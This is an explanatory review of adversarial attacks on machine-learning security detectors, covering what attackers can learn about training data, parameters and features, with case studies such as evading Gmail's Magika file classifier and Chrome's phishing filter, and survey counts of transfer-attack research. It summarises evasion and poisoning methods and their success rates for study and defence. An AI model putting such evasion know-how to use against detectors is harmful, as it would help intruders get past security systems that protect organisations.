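*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* describes what an attacker could learn about a network intrusion detector. The attacker already controls at least one computer inside an organisation and wants to extend that access without being detected. The paper assesses five things that would help: the training data, the trained model, the features, feedback from the detector, and control over the detector's input.

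An organisation that trains its own detector usually keeps the training data on a well-protected machine, sometimes in a separate part of the network. If a vendor trains the detector, even the customer probably doesn't have the data. Breaking into the vendor's network would be hard, but it could help the attacker against all of the vendor's customers.

The trained model is about as difficult to reach. The machine that runs it accepts connections from only a few devices, and a commercial product may hide its workings even from someone who gets in. The paper also points out that an attacker who controls the detector doesn't need subtle evasion, but this holds only if the attacker can change the detector. One who can only read its files would still have to evade it.

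The features a detector uses are easier to guess. All network detectors work from packets or from summaries of connections, such as how long they lasted and how many bytes they carried, so an expert will probably guess some of the features, but not all of them.

Feedback is harder to get from a deployed detector than in many laboratory attacks. The detector sends its alerts to administrators, not the intruder, and every test adds suspicious traffic that might set off another alarm. If the organisation automatically blocks whatever the detector flags, the intruder may be able to infer what was flagged. They could also buy the same product and query it privately, but would need to know which product the organisation uses and how it is configured.

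The attacker can change the traffic but cannot directly change the features that the detector computes from it, because that would require access to the detector's own processing.

The most realistic attacker therefore knows some of the features and has no training data, parameters or feedback. In a 2019 experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, which the paper reviews, knowing some of the features was enough to cut a detection rate from 99.9 to 70 per cent. In another experiment, an attacker who could also see the detector's verdicts evaded it almost 80 per cent of the time, with only dozens of queries. The paper's judgements about access come from reasoning about how organisations run their networks, not from records of intrusions, so they don't show how often intruders obtain the training data.

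### Detectors in the attacker's hands

A vendor that installs its detector on users' devices gives every attacker a private copy to test. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* describes an attack on the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. The researchers couldn't read the filter's code, but they could visit as many test pages as they liked and see whether the browser warned them. From the results, and without access to the training data, they worked out the learning algorithm, the parameters and the most important features, and lowered one page's score from 0.99 to 0.45. Miao (2023) later tested a newer version of the filter, in which a page has to get past two classifiers.

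Google published Magika, the file-type model in Gmail's malware defences, but not its training data. Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker with the model's parameters hardly needed the data. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90 per cent of 1,130 test files. When the altered files also had to remain valid, changing 13 bytes was enough to reach 90 per cent across seven common formats.

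Nasr and colleagues then tested what would happen if Gmail used different parameters from the public copy. The attacker still knew the architecture and the training method, and had similar data. To get this data, they followed Google's published account of how it had built the original collection and gathered 20 million files from VirusTotal and the code-sharing site GitHub. An attack computed on one surrogate and limited to ten bytes succeeded only 35 per cent of the time. But attackers who trained many surrogates and looked for changes that fooled all of them succeeded almost as often as they would have with the real parameters. Even when Gmail's model also read different parts of each file than the public copy did, an attacker with enough surrogates succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

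Similar data and computing power together largely made up for not knowing the model's parameters. But the attacker's data was always good, so the study doesn't show how an attacker with worse data would have done. VirusTotal belongs to Google, and few outsiders could gather files on that scale.

Besides hiding the parameters of Gmail's version of the model, Google scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model classifies them. An attacker with 512 surrogate models, trained with different keys, had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20 per cent of the time. Some of those successes may be ordinary errors, since changing many bytes at random also makes the model misclassify files. Scrambling also harmed accuracy on unaltered files less than adversarial training did. Adversarial training against 15-byte changes cut that accuracy from 99 per cent to below 90.

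The key hides part of the model's feature mapping from the attacker but does not change what the attacker knows about the training data. An attacker who obtained both the key and the model's parameters could still evade the model.

In all these figures, success means that Magika misidentified the file, which doesn't guarantee that malware reaches anyone, because Gmail has other checks. Nasr and colleagues got one malicious PDF through to their own account, but they had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed.

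### How criminals evade detectors

The attack on Gmail was practical, but researchers carried it out, not criminals. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses the records of a commercial phishing detector, which judges web pages by their appearance, to study what criminals do. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 uncertain ones to human analysts. Two of the paper's researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that someone might have altered to confuse the detector.

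Most of the 100 pages relied on simple tricks, such as blurred, cropped or missing logos and altered company names. Phishers have used some of these for decades against software that reads text in images. None of these tricks requires knowledge of the detector's parameters or training data. The other 4,500 pages had confused the detector because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for example when a company had a new logo. An attacker can benefit from such gaps without knowing they exist.

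The sample could easily have missed more sophisticated attacks, because it contains only pages that made the detector uncertain. An attack designed to make the detector confident in the wrong answer, as Demontis and colleagues recommend for transfer, would probably never have reached the analysts. The sample also comes from one company and one month, and a finished page rarely shows how its maker chose the changes. On a 2023 poster about the work, Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, but say that nobody can yet prove it.

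Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, cite the same study as evidence of over 9,000 "evasions" in a month, but that study counted pages the detector was unsure about, not successful attacks. They obtained hundreds of analyst-confirmed phishing pages that a similar detector had been unsure about. Most were poorly made, but some of the better ones fooled most of the 126 people in their experiment. A phishing page has to deceive people as well as the detector, which limits how far an attacker can usefully disguise it.

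Attackers with feedback and expertise can evade detectors without any training data. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could see each detector's scores but couldn't inspect the detector itself. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners had planned to copy the detectors, but this would have taken too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of how web pages work.

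The number of queries was a poor measure of effort. One person working alone made 608 queries and finished on day 12, while the two winners finished on day 42, partly because they were waiting to see how others did. Real phishers get much less feedback than the contestants did. To learn how the detector in the July 2022 study had classified their page, they would have had to subscribe to the company's product and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist.

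Attackers can learn even less about Facebook's spam defences. A post has to get past four layers, which check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and, finally, forbidden content. A spammer typically can't tell which layer blocked a post, and the same post may get different responses at different times. A surrogate trained on these responses would imitate a mixture of all four layers, not the content classifier that researchers usually attack.

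Cost may also explain why attackers prefer simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks, not optimising each one. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly concludes that the most practical attacks on network detectors are simple changes that need no queries and no knowledge of the model. However, it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real gradient attacks, so it isn't independent evidence on that point.

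Public incident reports can't show what proportion of attackers know the training data, or how much more often those attackers succeed. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held over 1,600 reports, but when Apruzzese and colleagues searched it, they got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Victims can't report attacks they never notice, and they have little reason to report attempts that fail. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that existing ways of collecting reports don't meet the needs of AI security. Researchers' own demonstrations can't answer these questions either, because researchers choose systems they can reach and are more likely to publish attacks that work.

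### Where attackers could get data

Public collections are the easiest source. Vendors and attackers can download malware from the same open repositories, and the files for the Magika surrogates came from sources that Google had named. Phishing detectors depend even more on public material. Draganovic and colleagues describe one that compares each page with a stored set of well-known companies' websites. Anyone can visit those sites, but an outsider doesn't know exactly which companies are in the set.

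Organisations that train their own network detectors can use their regular traffic as harmless examples. According to *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, they generate the malicious examples or take them from security feeds, services that share records of known attacks. An attacker who subscribes to the same feed may have many of the same malicious examples, but these help little against a detector that learns only from normal traffic.

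An attacker needs a position inside the network to see its normal traffic, and will see only part of that traffic from one computer. That may still be enough, as it was for the poisoning attacker who saw a single link of the Abilene network.

Attackers could get the actual training records from insiders or leaks. Employees who train a detector can usually read its data, and a breach at a vendor could expose the data behind many customers' detectors. None of these studies documents such a theft, so it is unclear how often attackers get data this way.

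Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often keep the training data private, as Google did with Magika. Nasr and colleagues couldn't release the data for their study either, but they offered to help other researchers collect similar data.

### What disclosure laws reveal

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training data, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum standard for these summaries.

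According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must name their web crawlers, state when they collected the data, describe the content, and list the top 10 per cent of the domains they collected from. Smaller companies must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers must also disclose whether they trained on users' interactions with their services.

If a provider discloses the sources and collection period of its training data, an attacker learns where the data came from, but not which records the provider kept. Someone planning to poison a future model would learn which sites the provider has used, but not whether it will use them again. The collection period could help with membership inference, because text written after it ended can't have been in that data and could serve as examples of non-members. However, newer text may differ from older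 text in ways unrelated to membership.

The summaries would be less useful for attacking a detector. An ordinary malware classifier isn't a general-purpose model, so its vendor doesn't have to publish a summary. If a vendor builds a detector on a large language model, the model provider's summary covers the original training data but not the malicious and harmless examples the vendor added.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to provide a similar summary, including the sources of the data and the approximate number of data points. The number could help a poisoner judge how much poison to add. But the law doesn't apply to a classifier that only sorts files, and it exempts generative systems whose sole purpose is security.

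## Surveys of the research, and why data knowledge is studied less

Companies guard their training data about as closely as their parameters, so researchers have equal reason to study attackers who lack either. In research on evasion, they often assume the attacker has the training data, but they rarely vary how much of it the attacker has and measure the effect. Whether they have studied knowledge of the data less than knowledge of the model depends on whether making that assumption counts as studying it.

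### Counts of published attacks

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that most evasion attacks on neural networks were white-box, which it defined to include knowledge of the training data. Many of these attacks use the model's gradients and never use the data, so early research covered both kinds of knowledge equally only by that definition.

Suciu and colleagues looked more closely at nine earlier attacks, examining what each paper assumed about the attacker and whether it tested different levels of knowledge. By their classification, seven of the nine papers varied the attacker's knowledge of the learning algorithm or model, and four varied knowledge of the training records. However, two of those four varied only the number of queries, and the other two both studied attacks that tamper with training. Only two of the nine varied knowledge of the features. The claim that model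 knowledge is better studied therefore seems to be true of architectures and parameters but not of features, though nine attacks are too few to settle the matter.

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) is a much larger review, covering 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker can't see. It sorts them by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's initial data. Quality means whether the distribution of that data overlaps completely, partly or not at all with that of the target's training data. Quantity means whether there is enough data to train a useful model.

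These categories give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for half of them. That half includes all eight combinations in which the attacker has plenty of data with partial or no overlap. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice, because anyone can download large amounts of roughly similar data, but few outsiders can sample from a company's own source. The category with the most published attacks covers attackers who can't query the target but have a surrogate trained on data like the target's.

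The gap is partly due to how the review sorted the attacks. An attacker who uses only a ready-made surrogate counts as having no data, however much data was used to train it. The study by Richards and colleagues therefore appears under insufficient data, although each of its surrogates was trained on half of a public collection. The "complete overlap" category also combines attackers who have the target's own records with those who have fresh records from the same distribution, so the review can't show how many papers distinguish between them.

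Research on model knowledge has gaps too. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for a target that returns scores for just its top few classes, although many commercial services work this way.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers and narrowed them to 20 by "quality and relevance". They aimed for papers from 2022 or later, but three of the 20 are older. Their tables list what each attack uses, with separate entries when a paper tests several kinds of attacker. Counting the entries gives the following totals:

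| **Type of attack** | **Entries** | **Use the target's training data** |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, without the parameters | 15 | 12 |
| With the parameters | 12 | 2 |
| With queries only | 4 | 0 |

Transfer attackers usually have the training data, but researchers seldom test what happens without it. Eight of the 20 papers test both an attacker who has the model's parameters and one who doesn't. Only two test transfer attacks with different kinds of data, and one of those also changes what the attacker knows about the architecture.

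Fenaux and Kerschbaum say that most of the transfer attacks they compared also rely on the defender's training function, meaning the training algorithm and its settings. The attacker uses it to train the surrogate, but the papers leave this assumption unstated. Fenaux and Kerschbaum don't report how many papers omit it, or how many omit the use of training data. Their tables list the full training function for 13 of the 15 transfer attacks, and the loss function and optimiser for the other two.

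The most recent of these counts concerns model stealing, in which an attacker tries to copy a model by querying it. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), papers on stealing image classifiers tend to assume that the attacker knows little. In the largest group, with at most 11 papers, the attacker uses a different architecture from the target's, has data from outside its problem domain, and sees only the labels it outputs. Data from the same problem domain was the least studied kind, although the review suggests that it may be the most practical for an attacker. Suya and colleagues had similarly suggested that research on evasion neglects the data a real attacker is most likely to have.

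### Success rates from different papers

Fenaux and Kerschbaum also compared the success rates that the papers report on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. These are the results for models without defences:

| **What the attacker had** | **ImageNet** | **CIFAR-10** |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters, with or without data | 97.1–100% | 99.96% |
| Queries, without data | 98.5–99.5% | 100% |
| The training data, without the parameters | 72.4–93.5% | 92.6% |
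| Other data from the same distribution, and the architecture | – | 87.0% |
| Only data from another distribution | – | 47.2% |

They conclude that transfer attacks may be easier than researchers had thought, because an attacker with the training data and training function can largely make up for not having the parameters. They also conclude that an attacker without the training data, or at least similar data, does much worse.

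The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. The 47.2 per cent comes from an attack called BIA on a single custom-built model, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum themselves call the result unreliable. The 92.6 per cent comes from a different attack, AEG, averaged over five standard networks. The attack or the target could therefore explain the 45-point gap as much as the data does.

AEG's own results offer a closer comparison. Against a ResNet-18 network, the attack succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time with the target's training data and 87.0 per cent with other records from the same distribution, although the second attacker also knew the architecture. Lacking the actual records may have lowered the success rate by about ten points. But the AEG paper doesn't report the second target's accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the two targets may not have been equally easy to attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum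 also mark the 87.0 per cent figure as unreliable.

Three ImageNet papers each tested one attack with and without the model's parameters. The success rates with and without them were 97.8 and 93.5 per cent for BIA, 100 and 79.7 per cent for ATA, and 97.1 and 72.4 per cent for LGV. These differences are also rough, because each paper used different networks for the two tests. LGV's lower average is largely due to its 45.4 per cent success rate against one network, Inception-v3. BIA succeeded 85.8 per cent of the time against a network of the same type.

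The permitted changes also differed. BIA could alter every pixel by up to 10/256 of its range, while ATA could completely rewrite 1,024 pixels. The LGV paper didn't specify a limit for its transfer attack. The tables don't list how many queries the query attacks needed, so a success rate near 100 per cent doesn't mean those attacks would be practical against a service that limits queries.

A fourth transfer attack on ImageNet, SSAH, succeeded only 19.1 per cent of the time. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's tables disagree about what data the attacker had. One lists only data from another distribution, while another lists the target's training data and more data from the same distribution. The result suggests that the right data matters a great deal if the first table is correct, but that an attacker can have excellent data and still fail if the second is. Fenaux and Kerschbaum leave SSAH out of their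 comparison because it did worse despite having more information.

All these figures include some mistakes that the target would have made without an attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore propose a score equal to the square of the attack success rate minus the square of the model's ordinary error rate. LGV's 45.4 per cent success rate against Inception-v3 becomes a score of 0.15, because that type of network misclassifies about 24 per cent of unaltered pictures.

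Against hardened CIFAR-10 models, AEG with the training data appears to do as well as attacks with the parameters, but this may only be because most of its targets had weaker defences. Its five success rates average 42.5 per cent (Fenaux and Kerschbaum print 47.5), while two attacks that used the parameters averaged 41.7 and 42.1 per cent. Four of AEG's five targets used the same defence, ensemble adversarial training. Against the fifth, which used another form of adversarial training, AEG succeeded only 21.6 per cent of the time.

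### Known parameters and the worst case

An evasion attacker who has the model's parameters has little use for the training data, which is much of the reason data knowledge is studied less. Five of the 12 attacks with known parameters in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's tables use no data. Suciu and colleagues marked knowledge of the training records "irrelevant" for two standard white-box evasion attacks. They did the same for a poisoning attack on support vector machines, which is harder to justify because a poisoner has to predict the effect of retraining. The attacker's access to parameters also doesn't explain why researchers so seldom vary the data in transfer attacks, where it does matter.

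Security engineers also have a long tradition of planning for the worst case. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the detector works, because secrets can leak. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) similarly says that white-box attacks are studied extensively because people want models that are secure against them. It adds that researchers can analyse such attacks mathematically and use them to find a model's weaknesses.

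*REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors, gives two practical reasons for white-box tests. First, a vendor hardening its own detector has complete access to it, and so can test it against the strongest realistic attacker. Second, if an attacker with limited access fails, the vendor can't tell whether the detector is robust or the attacker missed a weakness.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't by itself favour knowledge of the model over knowledge of the data, because a detector has no obvious equivalent of a cipher's key and a strict worst case would include both. But the data adds little once an evasion attacker has the parameters, so researchers can leave it out and still test the worst case. The principle also discourages research on partial knowledge of any kind. Fenaux and Kerschbaum say that neglecting the details of attackers' knowledge mattered less in 2017 and 2018, when most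 papers assumed the attacker knew nearly everything.

Researchers have a reason to use a white-box attacker when most earlier papers do. For example, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* uses a white-box attack partly because all existing defences for the type of model it studied assumed that attack.

Security companies don't always follow Kerckhoffs's principle. According to Suciu and colleagues, they often rely on secret features to make their detectors harder to attack. A commercial malware detector might have a publicly known architecture, private training data from customers' computers, and both known and secret features. Its attackers would know the architecture but not the data, the opposite of what most transfer experiments assume.

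### Shared benchmarks

Most image researchers use the same few public datasets. Someone testing a transfer attack can download two networks with different architectures, both trained on ImageNet, and use one as the surrogate and the other as the target. The attacker then benefits from the target's exact training data, even if the researcher never considered whether a real attacker would have it. Suya and colleagues point out that a ready-made surrogate can give an attacker this advantage implicitly, and warn that such models may not be available in other fields, especially where security is critical.

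This is probably the best explanation for why 12 of the 15 transfer attacks use the target's training data. It would also explain why the attacker usually knows the target's classes. Richards and colleagues reviewed earlier transfer studies that didn't query the target and found that all of them either assumed perfect knowledge of the classes or didn't discuss the question.

Shared benchmarks also make architectures much easier to vary than data. Public model libraries offer many architectures trained on the same dataset, but rarely the same architecture trained on different, controlled parts of it. A researcher can compare architectures by downloading models, but usually has to train new ones to compare levels of data overlap.

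### No common scale

Researchers can choose from familiar levels when they vary the attacker's knowledge of the model, such as the parameters, the architecture, or the target's scores or labels. Knowledge of the training data has no standard levels, and researchers disagree even about what a white-box attacker knows. *Divided We Fall* (2025) gives this attacker full knowledge of the training data, though it says real attackers can't get such access. *TabAttackBench* (2025), which tests attacks on tabular data, assumes the attacker knows only the distribution of the training data. Guo and colleagues require the attacker to know only the architecture and parameters.

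*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) criticises the white-box/black-box division for combining different kinds of information. It describes an attack by six components: the goal, knowledge of the model, the predictions the attacker sees, any explanations of those predictions, other data and knowledge, and the query budget. Two attacks are comparable only if the components relevant to their goal match. Yet it includes knowledge of the training data in knowledge of the model, and has a separate component for the attacker's other data.

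Two measures of data overlap can also give opposite results. An attacker may have none of the target's training records but many others from the same distribution. Suya and colleagues compare distributions, so their scheme treats this as complete overlap, while the ratio used by Richards and colleagues is zero because it counts shared records.

The lack of a scale for data knowledge makes results harder to compare, but it is probably as much an effect of neglect as a cause. Researchers could try several data sets, as they already do with architectures, which have no natural scale either.

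### Private data and computing costs

Vendors rarely share their labelled data, so researchers can seldom measure how closely an outsider's collection resembles it. Vendors rarely share their models' parameters either, but a researcher can train a substitute model to attack. It is much harder to create a realistic substitute for data that a vendor collected from its customers over several years.

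Researchers can still run controlled experiments when real data is private, by dividing a public collection between a simulated defender and attacker, as Han and Rubinstein did with handwritten digits. Secrecy therefore better explains why few experiments use realistic differences between the two sides' data than why so few vary the data at all.

Computing time was a serious obstacle for Richards and colleagues. Training one CIFAR-100 model took 1.25 hours on a graphics processor (GPU). Each of their 25 combinations of class and record overlap needed a new surrogate and a new target, and training those 50 models took 62.5 GPU hours. Five repetitions brought the total to 312.5 GPU hours before they ran any attacks.

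For ImageNet, they estimated about 40,000 GPU hours, or four and a half years on one GPU. This isn't directly comparable with the 312.5 hours, because it seems to include the attacks as well as the training. They separately estimated 11,100 hours for the standard attack and 29,900 for the masked version, which repeatedly hides some of the surrogate's classes. The masked version requires an unusual amount of computation and would account for nearly three-quarters of the total.

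A design that needs less compute could keep the same target for all 25 combinations and train only a new surrogate for each. That would take 26 models per repetition instead of 50, or 162.5 GPU hours for five repetitions on CIFAR-100. But the results would depend on only five targets, so one unusual target would affect them more.

The computation required is a good reason why few researchers have varied overlap on large image collections, but it doesn't justify the lack of such studies on smaller detectors. For example, Suciu and colleagues tested 1,717 poisoning attacks on a linear malware detector under each of 11 conditions, and the DUMB group trained 240 target models for each of its image tasks. Poisoning researchers also have to retrain or update the target to test an attack, yet they often specify the attacker's data more carefully than evasion researchers do.

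### Where researchers do specify the data

Poisoning researchers can't ignore the training data, because the attacker changes it. According to *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), a poisoning attacker with limited knowledge typically knows the features and the learning algorithm but not the training data, and has to collect similar data. In evasion research, the typical transfer attacker has the training data but not the model.

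Privacy researchers also need to say what the attacker already knows about the data, since otherwise they can't tell what the model has revealed. Truex and colleagues graded their membership inference attackers entirely by knowledge of the data, and differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every record but one. Any claim that researchers have neglected data knowledge should therefore be limited to evasion attacks.

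Some studies separate the two kinds of knowledge. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) describes three attackers of detectors that monitor a vehicle's internal network. The first has full access to the architecture and the training data. The second has only the training data, and the third has neither and trains a surrogate on similar but independent data. Any difference between the second and third attackers' results should come from their data. None of the attackers knows the architecture but lacks the training data, so the study can't show whether data would matter as much to someone who already knew the architecture.

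### Who varied the data first

Richards and colleagues say their 2021 paper was the first to study how the degree of data overlap affects transfer, and the first to examine class overlap. Earlier researchers had already varied the attacker's data, though less systematically. In work first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues compared an attacker who had the detector with one who had only 100 other files. In 2014, Šrndić and Laskov published a framework that, according to Suciu and colleagues, described attackers by what they knew about the features, training set and classifier. Han and Rubinstein published their experiment with separate sets of digits in 2017.

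The closest precedent is the 2018 work of Suciu and colleagues. It covered evasion as well as poisoning, although Richards and colleagues say it covered only poisoning. In its evasion attack on handwritten digits, an attacker with 70 per cent of the training records did much worse than a fully informed one. Two others, who had 80 per cent of the records and some similar ones, succeeded 18 and 19 per cent of the time, hardly any better than the one with 70 per cent.

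Suciu and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed much less often when the attacker has fewer of the training records. But all the attackers who had to train a surrogate model did about equally badly, so lacking the target model may have mattered more than having fewer records.

Richards and colleagues were therefore probably the first to vary record overlap in steps from none to all, and to vary class overlap. Earlier work had already studied what evasion attackers know about the training data. Suya and colleagues cite the Richards paper as evidence that less overlap can greatly weaken an attack, although the paper's results varied from one collection to another.
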